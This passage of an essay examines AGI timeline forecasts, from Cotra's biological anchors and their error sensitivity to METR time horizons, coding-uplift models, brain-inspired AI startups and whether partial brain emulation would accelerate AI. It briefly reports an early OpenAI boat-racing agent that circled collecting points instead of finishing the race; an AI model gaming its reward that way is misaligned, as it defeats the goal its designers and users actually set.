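The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Most of the computation counted in that anchor comes from tiny worms. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system doing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and multiplied these figures by the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared.

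The last step is to estimate when anyone could afford this much computing. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra took 2050 as her median.

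### How far an error moves the date

Suppose the largest training run can use C₀ operations today, and that this amount grows by a factor g every year. A requirement of R comes within reach after T years, where C₀ × gᵀ = R. Solving for T gives:

T = log₁₀(R / C₀) / log₁₀ g

If the estimate of R is wrong by a factor of 10ᵏ, the date moves by k / log₁₀ g years. At fourfold annual growth, a hundredfold error moves it by 2 / 0.602, or about 3.3 years. Moravec could defend his forecast the same way. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, he says that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years, which implies that computing power doubles roughly every year.

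Cotra's forecast magnifies errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. A tenfold increase in the AI model's FLOP/s raises the computation needed for training about a hundredfold, because a larger model needs more computation per example and also more examples.

| Yearly growth | Shift from a 100-fold error in training FLOP | Shift from a 100-fold error in the brain's FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
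| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 22.7 years |
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 4-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

The last row is close to the recent rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that the computing power available for a frontier training run has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, while better algorithms roughly triple its effectiveness each year. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 10.7 a year. Cotra's requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, so this combined rate is the right one to use with them.

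At that rate, Carlsmith's whole range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s corresponds to about eight years. Mistakenly using the emulation figure of 10¹⁹ instead of 10¹⁵ would also make the forecast about eight years too late.

These shifts are in the forecast and need not change when AGI arrives. If new findings about neurons raised the best estimate for the brain from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, someone using Cotra's method would push the forecast date back by about four years, but AI developers would still be training the same models on the same chips. The forecast should probably move by less than four years, because the brain shows how much computing is enough for intelligence rather than how much an engineered system needs.

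### Objections and replies

Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that forecasts of this kind can't work even if the brain estimate is right. In his view, the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing an AGI would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they know very little about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the prediction.

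He also thinks the brain is a poor guide to how much computing intelligence needs. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does at a glance can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps one after another, and it can imitate a parallel machine by taking the parallel steps in turn, but a slow parallel machine generally can't imitate a fast sequential one. Some tasks that take a lot of computation in a brain should therefore take little on a computer. This is a good reason to believe AGI could run on much less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but we can't infer from it when anyone will learn to build one that does.

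Carlsmith had already accepted that his methods don't find the minimum amount of computing needed. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. He argues that training one enormous model is a crude way to build an AGI, so the date by which it would work is a rough upper limit, and a better idea could only bring AGI sooner. This is a fair defence of using the method to set limits, but a weaker defence of Cotra's forecast, because she also used the model to estimate a median date.

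Another objection concerns Cotra's estimate of how much less efficient AI might be than a brain. The estimate drew on a short investigation of other technologies, which found that artificial devices typically use 10 to 1,000 times more energy than their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, points out that we can learn almost nothing about machine learning in 2020 by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves. The same comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

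This criticism seems right, and the evolution anchor has a similar problem. By Cotra's figures, training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took less computing than nervous systems performed in one second of evolutionary history. If evolution were a good guide, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. Cotra argued from this comparison that the evolution anchor is probably too high, and gave it a weight of only 10%. Alexander also reports that using only the anchor for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

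### Why the forecast was too late

Cotra's median of 2050 now looks much too late, mainly because of inputs unrelated to the brain. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* noted that she spent most of her time on the training requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending.

A 2022 forecasting tournament showed how much those inputs matter. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put forecasts from about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions, into Cotra's model without changing its training requirement. The chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. Growth turned out to be faster than Cotra had assumed, so the change went in the wrong direction.

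Alexander traces most of Cotra's error to her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because developers might find it harder to improve at a broad task than at a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in Cotra's model, according to Alexander.

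GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. By a rough calculation from that starting point, training compute would reach the medium-horizon requirement in about 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. The choice of anchor also matters less when growth is fast. At the slower rate, training compute would reach the short-horizon requirement in 2036 and the long-horizon one in 2045, but at the faster rate it would reach them in 2029 and 2034.

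John Crox reviewed Tom Davidson's later version of the model and found that Epoch's growth figures moved its AGI date to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that Cotra's approach was sound apart from one or two bad inputs. But the 2030 date only weakly supports the brain estimate, because with growth this fast, many different estimates would give a date around 2030. The faster growth also reaches the lifetime anchor by about 2025, when no AGI appeared, so that anchor was probably too low.

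Yudkowsky had expected AGI before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better first. Alexander credits him with being right about the timing, but notes that no better approach has appeared and that progress has remained fairly predictable. Yudkowsky's case is stronger than this suggests, because since 2024 developers have improved their models by letting them reason for longer before they answer, which Cotra's model did not measure. This was the kind of new idea that a graph of training compute leaves out, although it did not replace deep learning.

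### What forecasters measure now

Forecasters no longer need to rely so heavily on estimates from the brain, because they can measure AI systems that already do substantial work. METR, for example, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If the time horizon doubles steadily every four months, it will take about 18 months, or 4.4 doublings, to grow from eight hours to a working month of about 170 hours.

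The August 2026 model from the AI Futures Project predicts when AI will become an "Automated Coder", good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. An earlier version relied on time horizons alone. The project found two serious weaknesses in that approach. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and forecasters disagree about whether the trend will speed up.

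They now give most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simplified version of this method, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The wait is then:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

The most important uncertainty is the present uplift. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of about 4 in an April 2026 survey, though they may have overestimated it. If the other two numbers stay the same, the wait is about 44 months with an uplift of 1.04 and about 13 months with an uplift of 4.

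A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. It is the least direct method, because revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing the company uses to serve customers. All three methods give similar dates, which the authors find somewhat encouraging. However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views.

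Sarma and colleagues warn that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and that outsiders can't easily see how much AI is speeding up research inside a company. They consider this speedup the most relevant early sign of rapid progress, so they recommend that companies track it themselves.

The AI Futures Project's model does not use the brain directly. Like Cotra's, it tracks effective compute, but it sets the amount required from time horizons, coding uplift or revenue instead of from neurons and synapses, so a new estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would not change its forecast. The brain remains useful as evidence that human-level intelligence doesn't need an impossible amount of computing, and forecasters might rely on it again if present trends broke down. The choice between anchors would then matter much more. At the recent rate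 of growth, effective compute would take about five years to rise from Cotra's short-horizon requirement to her long-horizon one, but if it grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 28.

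## Whether machine learning lacks something only the brain can supply

Forecasts that extend today's trends assume that present methods will keep improving until they produce AGI. Some researchers doubt this because they think the brain learns in a way that current AI does not, and that machine learning will stall until somebody works out how the brain does it. If they are right, brain-inspired AI could reach AGI before scaling does, without anyone finishing an emulation.

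For that to happen, three things must be true. The brain must have a learning algorithm that current systems lack. Steady improvement of current methods must be unable to produce AGI without that algorithm. And studying brains must be the fastest way to find it. Most of the evidence people cite supports only the first claim, and the other two could be false even if the first is true.

### One algorithm in the cortex

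Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes an unusually full case that machine learning is missing an algorithm. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks they all start from random settings and run more or less the same learning algorithm, whether they end up handling vision, language or planning. *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years* describes a similar view long held by Hawkins, who runs the brain-research company Numenta.

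Byrnes points out that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 6 × 10⁹ bits. Naming the target of one synapse among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a complete list for 170 trillion synapses would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits, a million times more than the genome can hold. Genes can therefore supply only a rough plan and some rules for learning the rest. Evolution also had little time to change the design after humans split from chimpanzees, yet people used the same brain to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core".

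This is a good argument that a compact and very general learning algorithm exists, but a weaker argument that machine learning doesn't already have one. The first reply to Byrnes's post says that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, so that core is compact too.

Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm is different because nobody can reproduce what it does. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about the cortex's layers, but the theories contradict one another, and simulations of them are toy models. He reasons that a correct and complete theory would let programmers build a system that could see, talk and run a company.

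A recent theory would undercut this if it holds up. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Real neurons have no obvious channel for sending errors backwards. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that they don't need one, because the error is present in how their activity changes over time. The cortex passes through one state (the "minus" phase, its expectation) and then another (the "plus" phase, the outcome). In simplified form, a connection's strength w changes by:

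Δw = ε · x · (y⁺ − y⁻)

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y⁻ and y⁺ are the receiving neuron's activity in the two phases, and ε sets the speed of learning. Neurons in the cortex excite each other in both directions, so information about the outcome reaches all of them. O'Reilly calculates that the difference between y⁺ and y⁻ closely approximates the signal backpropagation would compute.

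If O'Reilly is right, a cortex and a language model learn by similar rules, and the brain's advantages must come from somewhere else, such as its wiring or built-in drives. However, O'Reilly requires any adequate theory to approximate an algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, which favours backpropagation from the outset. Nobody has used the theory to build something that does what a cortex does, so it fails Byrnes's test for now. Whether the brain has a fundamentally different algorithm is still an open question.

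Byrnes also expects the brain's algorithm to need very little computing. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI from scratch with a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the AGI would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Spread over 30 years of growing up (about 10⁹ seconds), that is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. His guess could be right only if the brain does much less useful computing than Carlsmith's central estimate, or if an AGI needs far less experience than a child.

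### What brains still do better

Zador, Escola and colleagues made a broader case for learning from brains in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They called for investment in "NeuroAI", research that combines neuroscience and AI. They also proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver would have to build dams as well as a real one and an artificial squirrel would have to leap through trees. Such abilities evolved over more than 500 million years, while language appeared only recently. They said AI should copy animals' flexibility and low energy use.

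Their paper came out just before ChatGPT, and AI has since done many kinds of office work without matching a squirrel's physical skills. The embodied test is still a fair measure of what robots lack. But AGI needs to do cognitive work, and a system could design a bridge or draft a contract without being able to climb a tree. For AGI, it matters more whether lacking any of the brain's advantages limits what AI can do in that kind of work.

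The most striking of these advantages is the brain's ability to learn from little data. The startup Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. A rough count of words supports the lower figure. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 150 million by age 20, while a language model might train on 15 trillion, which is 100,000 times as many.

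The count somewhat overstates people's advantage. It leaves out everything a child sees and touches, and the model also learns far more facts, in far more languages, than any person. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research nonprofit Convergent Research, offers another reason for caution in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He says people may be better mainly at learning things that matter in the human world, such as faces and social decisions, because evolution gave them a head start. That head start would help little in predicting how a protein folds.

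A small experiment shows both the appeal and the limits of brain-like learning. *Fruit fly-inspired AI learns smells quickly with far less memory*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes Spi-Fly, a network that researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology modelled on a fruit fly's sense of smell. In the fly, each odour reaches about 2,000 cells, and inhibition then silences roughly 95% of them, leaving about 100 active. If those cells were chosen at random, two odours would share only about five. A fly can therefore learn a new smell without disturbing much of what it knows about the others.

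Spi-Fly copies this arrangement with 1,000 hidden neurons. On recordings of ten chemical compounds, it reached its best performance after three presentations of each, and on synthetic data with 18 odours it needed only one. But conventional training overtook it on the synthetic data after many repetitions. A less data-efficient learner can therefore end up better when data are plentiful, so data efficiency matters most for AGI in work that offers few examples to learn from, such as running an unusual company or starting a new science.

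Continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, is harder to dismiss. Like a frozen emulation, a language model has no lasting way to learn once its training ends. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI researchers mostly treat this as a problem of managing context, which means choosing what text the model sees.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, predicts that this approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. A model can write notes to use later, much as it already summarises a conversation that gets too long. Newer models are also better at deciding which notes matter. In the essayist's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Anthropic's Claude ignored it.

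Byrnes doubts that notes are enough. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he argues more narrowly that a model doesn't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating people who have it. A year in a job changes someone's brain, and a model that copies their behaviour afterwards gets the result of those changes without the process that made them. He warns readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence.

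The point seems right, but there are at least two ways around the problem. A company could retrain its models every few weeks on the work they have done, which would be expensive but needs no new algorithm. Or notes might cover most of what matters in most jobs. An experienced nurse could not write down everything that makes her good, so notes will probably miss some of it. Still, a model that starts with broad medical knowledge has less to learn on the ward than a trainee does.

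Energy efficiency is the brain's clearest advantage and the least relevant to when AGI arrives. A 600-watt data-centre chip uses about 30 times as much power as the brain, which runs on 20 watts. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip's electricity costs about $630 a year. Even if an artificial worker needed ten chips to itself, its electricity would cost about $6,300 a year, well below most professional salaries in rich countries. Lower power use would let AGI spread faster and run on phones, but the first AGI could be very inefficient.

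Innate rewards are another candidate. Brains are born with drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity that steer what they learn. Within minutes of birth, babies prefer patterns that resemble faces. Developers now train language models with rewards too, but mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as code and mathematics. As Transformer notes, people can also learn in open-ended situations where it is unclear which action produced the result.

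A missing reward system would not necessarily give a new kind of AI an advantage over language models, however. If the cortex's job resembles what language models already do, developers could add better rewards to a language model without replacing it. Marblestone thinks the present reliance on human text may be fortunate, because models trained on it pick up roughly normal human values. Learning from rewards alone can go wrong. In one early OpenAI experiment, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

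### How far scaling has got

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argued that the brain's algorithm was better and predicted that language models would never scale to superintelligence, even with more reinforcement learning or added tools. He said the world would probably find out quite soon. His standard for AGI was a system that could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He expected language models to remain useful tools for researchers but never to become researchers themselves.

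Eighteen months later, most of the evidence suggests there is no ceiling on AI's ability to do paid work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

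The odds of success (successes per failure) rose from about 0.026 to 0.70, or 27-fold, in thirteen months. At the same rate, the score would pass 90% in about ten more months. This trend is weak evidence because it rests on only two points, and the remaining projects may be hard for different reasons. Fable's lead also came suddenly, since Anthropic's own table gave about 21% for its earlier Opus 5.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But progress should slow as a method nears its limit, and there is no sign of slowing here.

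Mathematics is a more direct test of another idea in Byrnes's post, that training on human text limits a model to existing human knowledge. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, similarly told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net that always has small holes, however much data its makers add. His startup, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with explicit rules and concepts to try to fill those holes.

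In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that can stay unsolved despite a $1 million prize. An AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. That same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest way to multiply two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*. A system that could only recombine what people had written would be unlikely to disprove what so many experts expected.

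The Riemann hypothesis still illustrates Byrnes's original point, since a proof existed all along and people failed to find it for more than 160 years. A learning algorithm could likewise exist and remain undiscovered. But the results count against his expectation that AI would remain a mundane research tool. They don't, however, show that present methods work equally well outside mathematics, where no program can check each step and reward success.

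Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) gives the doubters better evidence. Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. On average, Fable 5.2 got 82% of the way to it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

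These weaknesses rule out AGI for the moment, although two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. One would expect the same weaknesses whether present AI lacks some human way of learning and judging or its methods work but need another year or two of training on messier tasks. Repeating the tests in late 2027 could help distinguish between these explanations, if the scores on judgement barely moved while those on other work kept rising.

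Not long ago, experts were much more doubtful about scaling. In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, published the results in March 2025.

AGI has not arrived, so that majority has not been proved wrong, but it now looks too confident. Much depends on what respondents meant by "current approaches". Those who meant only training larger models on more text may turn out to be right, since developers made much of the recent progress by adding reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Any who expected those additions to stop producing gains soon were probably wrong. Researchers who doubt scaling also do not necessarily look to the brain for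 what is missing. Cao wants explicit rules, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun wants "world models", systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions, mostly from video and other sensory data.

### Who would find it first

Investors are putting substantial money into alternatives. Fortune (2026) calls the new companies "neolabs" and quotes Sara Hooker of Adaption Labs, one of these companies, as saying that the industry has reached a "reckoning point" where larger models will no longer bring the gains they once did. The companies differ widely in how much they plan to borrow from the brain.

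Flourish plans to take the most from the brain. It is equipping its own laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, groups of neurons that run through the depth of the cortex, and hopes to turn the principles it finds there into AI that learns continuously. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier led the development of Internet Explorer, founded the company in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. In June 2026 it raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

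The Latvian news site bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), which cites WIRED, reports that Reardon wants a "synthetic AI brain" that runs on 50 watts or less. Flourish admitted it had no results to show yet, but it hopes for a breakthrough within five years. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, also citing WIRED, reports a timeline of seven to ten years for a full equivalent of the human brain. Nearer-term plans include a memory system modelled on the hippocampus and a version for consumer devices.

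Flourish's project is much cheaper than an emulation because it doesn't need a whole connectome. If Byrnes and Hawkins are right about the cortex, one column might be enough to reveal the learning algorithm. Researchers have already mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which is larger than a typical column (about half a millimetre across), and recorded the activity of many of its neurons. But nobody has yet derived a general learning algorithm from these data, so a lack of wiring data was not the only obstacle. Flourish might still succeed with more columns, better chemistry and a team that knows what AI developers need.

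The AI startup Flapping Airplanes treats the brain as evidence that better learning is possible and is less interested in copying it. Its founders call the brain "the floor, not the ceiling" for AI (Bellan, Korosec and colleagues, 2026). They are open to replacing gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in nearly all machine learning. The company raised $180 million in its first round at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Harvard's Department of Statistics (2026), where one founder studied. It has since raised another $1 billion at a reported valuation of $6 billion (UA.News, *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*). Some of its known work is ordinary engineering, such as software that keeps graphics processors from sitting idle.

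| Company | Reported funding | What it wants to add | Use of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | $500 million | Continual learning on little power | Studies real cortex in its own laboratory |
| Flapping Airplanes | About $1.2 billion | Learning from far less data | Proof that it can be done |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | Over $1 billion | World models | Loose inspiration |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Over $1 billion | Learning by trial and error, without human data | Little |
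| Core Automation (Jerry Tworek) | Seeking $500 million to $1 billion | Continual learning from 100 times less data | Little |

The only company among the first four that studies brains directly received less than a seventh of the money the four have raised. Investors can be wrong, but the funding split affects which group succeeds first. If the brain has a mechanism that AI needs, several well-funded groups are looking for it through software experiments, which take hours or days, while preparing and imaging brain tissue takes months.

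Engineers have found one of the brain's methods this way before. In the 1980s, Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning, in which a system learns from the gap between successive predictions of reward. Researchers realised only years later that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm. Even Byrnes, who thinks the answer is in the cortex, expects it to come from researchers who play with small models and publish their results online. He thinks that once they have the outline, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details.

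AI systems could also discover whatever machine learning lacks. Marblestone told Transformer that scaling alone might not solve continual learning but might produce an AI researcher that does. He considers this unlikely soon, because he expects language models to struggle to come up with ideas beyond the methods that created them. The proofs of November 2026 weaken his doubt, although a new learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof. If the AI Futures Project is right that automated researchers will probably arrive in 2027, those researchers could try thousands of ideas before Flourish finishes its first five years.

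The forecast dates favour scaling in any case. Flourish hopes for a breakthrough by 2031, which would only be a first step. Byrnes, writing in June 2025, thought the new kind of AI would take "probably 5–25 years", or until 2030 to 2050. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is November 2030. The brain's algorithm would lead to general AI first only if scaling is slower than most forecasters expect or somebody finds the algorithm near the early end of Byrnes's range.

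Byrnes would reply that the new approach could overtake existing ones very quickly. He thinks it will look unimportant until just before it succeeds, and that reaching superintelligence from that point would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work and at most about two years. He compares it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself board games, which had to reach the level of a skilled human without copying anyone and then went far beyond it with little further work. On this view, the lack of impressive brain-inspired AI in 2026 is only weak evidence against him.

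The first person to reply to Byrnes's post disputes the comparison and estimates that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one took around 30 to 300 times more computing. Early versions of a brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient too, and developers would run them on their biggest clusters and combine them with language models. In that case, brain-like ideas would speed up scaling instead of overtaking it. This seems more likely, because companies already own the chips and the language models and would have good reason to use them.

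Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at about 50%. Suppose that in half of those cases the idea is something brains do, and that in a fifth of these, people studying brains find it before engineers or AI systems. Brain research would then have a 5% chance of supplying the decisive idea (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2), though the last two numbers are invented. Someone with views closer to Byrnes's might raise each of the first two numbers to 90%, but would still get only 16%. Anyone who thinks brain research is the most likely source of AGI because machine learning lacks an algorithm also has to explain why neuroscientists would find that algorithm before everyone else who is looking.

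## Whether partial emulations would speed up AI

Brain research could speed up AGI even if it does not supply the decisive idea. Developers might use a new learning rule or a copied circuit to improve systems they already have. This is a problem for anyone who wants emulation to arrive before other kinds of AGI, because the research needed for emulation could speed those up too.

Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014. As Eth summarises it, technology that advances emulation often also advances brain-inspired AI, which Bostrom thought was the most dangerous route to AGI. Brain-inspired AI would be messier than AI that programmers design from scratch, and so harder to give the right values. It would also lack the compassion that an emulation might inherit from the person scanned. So even someone who thought emulation was safer than ordinary AI might do better to promote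 ordinary AI, if pushing for emulation was likely to produce brain-inspired AI instead.

The worry predates the book. Byrnes writes that people concerned about AI's dangers have traditionally thought it desirable but unrealistic for emulation to arrive before other AGI. His example is a report from the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

In Bostrom's version, brain-inspired AI could itself become the first AGI. But AGI would also come sooner if language model developers borrowed a single useful part of such a system. The most detailed argument, which covers both possibilities, is in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay that calls emulation research harmful by default. Its author claims that any project aiming at a human emulation will produce many partial emulations on the way. Some features of the brain are much harder to copy than others, so the project will probably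 get stuck with only some of them working. AI developers will then use whatever works, because nobody can keep such results secret for long.

The author thinks that solving nearly all the problems would be very good, but that solving between 5% and 95% would be bad. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has a list of the problems to count. The author sees a precedent in AI safety research, arguing that safety researchers who worked openly on how powerful AI functions sped up its development, while those who avoided the subject never worked out how to make AGI safe.

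### Getting stuck halfway

The claim that some parts of brain emulation are harder than others has the best support. Researchers can record spikes in a living animal far more easily than changes in gene activity, which unfold over hours. They can learn something about the rest of the cortex by studying one piece of it well, but deeper regions contain many dissimilar groups of cells, some rare and most hard to reach. More money would speed up all of this work, but researchers would still finish the hardest parts long after the easiest.

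For contrast, the author imagines a scanning project that produces no brain data until it is 95% complete, then produces all of it at once. Other people could use none of its results before then. The field's actual history is very different, since researchers have complete wiring maps of the worm and the fly but no complete model of either.

However, uneven progress speeds up AI only if the useful parts come early. AI developers would probably learn most from plasticity, which is also the part furthest behind. If plasticity comes last, a project could be close to a whole emulation before it produced much that others could use, and they might have little time to use it before the emulation was finished.

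Byrnes gives two reasons to expect a substantial gap anyway. People who understood most of the brain's algorithms could build a brain-like AGI by inventing substitutes for the rest, but an emulation needs the originals. The natural way to run those algorithms on a chip may also differ from the way neurons run them. That would matter little to someone training a new AGI, but the builders of an emulation would have to convert a person's existing memories into the new format and might lose some of them. Both reasons are plausible, and they suggest that brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation even if researchers worked out plasticity late.

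### Copying without understanding

A cautious project might try to avoid producing anything that others could use. In principle, with a scanner that recorded every atom, the builders could copy and run a whole brain without learning how any part of it worked. If the attempt failed, they could close the project and publish nothing.

The essay accepts that this is coherent but questions whether any real project could do it. Every proposal for making emulation affordable leaves something out, so the builders have to learn what they can safely omit. They would need to test small models, assemble partial datasets and simplify their account of the neuron. Equipment that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex first.

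Byrnes agrees that blind copying is impractical, but he finds this reassuring. He says the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it had to simulate the game's individual transistors. By the same reasoning, a piece of copied brain would help AI developers little until someone understood its algorithm. He therefore worries much less about copying than about research that reveals how the cortex learns.

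Another precaution would be to leave out plasticity. Supporters reason that the brain's slow molecular changes contain the dangerous algorithms, while its important computations happen in fast electrical signals, so a project could copy the signals alone. That would produce the frozen emulation described earlier, which might behave like a person for 30 seconds or a minute. The essay's author thinks it would be about as useful as a current language model.

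One commenter hoped to make such copies more useful by having them pass smaller questions to each other. This is hard because each copy can work for only 30 seconds. An eight-hour job would take 960 copies working one after another, and a copy that read 250 words a minute would use all its time reading 125 words of notes. Running many copies in parallel would help with some problems, but the author asked what they would add to existing AI, which can work for much longer than 30 seconds. Leaving out plasticity would reduce the spillover mainly by making the emulation less useful.

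### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Most realistic plans involve some guesswork, because researchers can't record every neuron in a large brain. According to The Brighter Side of News, Ruohan Zhang's review of digital twins proposes combining detailed maps of small regions, statistics about cell types and connections elsewhere, and MRI scans of the whole brain.

Machine learning is an obvious way to fill in the rest. The builders would leave some of the model's values open and use training to find ones that make the whole model behave properly. Researchers have done this with models of the fly, training one to perform a task and another to reproduce flies' behaviour.

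The essay's author objects that training finds parts that work more easily than it finds the parts a human has. A simple formula shows why. Suppose the builders choose the unknown values θ to minimise:

L(θ) = M(θ) + λF(θ)

Here M measures how badly the model matches recordings from the brain, F measures how badly it performs its tasks, and λ sets how much performance counts. Plentiful recordings largely determine θ, but if recordings are scarce, many settings of θ match them about equally well, and training picks whichever performs best. The resulting mind might resemble the person for half a minute and then diverge, because it would be learning by rules that no human brain uses.

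If builders produced a competent mind by combining emulated parts of a brain with machine learning, the method's success would matter more for the date of AGI than the mind's loss of human qualities. The builders would have shown AI developers how to combine the two, and a developer who wanted a capable system could keep improving the combination without caring how human it remained.

Builders can limit the problem by using measurements wherever possible. A 2021 study of mouse cortex found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its electrical strength, so modellers could estimate the strength from a scan. But strength is only one property, and the author points out that changes over hours or days would be much harder to infer. Human emulations are the most likely to depend on training and end up less human than their builders intended, because human recordings are so sparse.

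### What AI developers could use

Another commenter thought a project could safely begin with flies and mice, because an emulated mouse would not turn into a superintelligence however long it ran. The author replied that other people could make the emulation dangerous by enlarging its cortex many times over and training the result like any other AI.

It is unclear whether developers could build a human-scale system by joining copies of an emulated mouse brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, but a map of one mouse's brain shows only how the neurons connect within that brain, not how to join 1,200 copies. Developers would need the rules by which a cortex grows and learns, which a map alone does not reveal. They could instead train the connections between copies by ordinary machine learning, but then they might do just as well without the mouse emulation.

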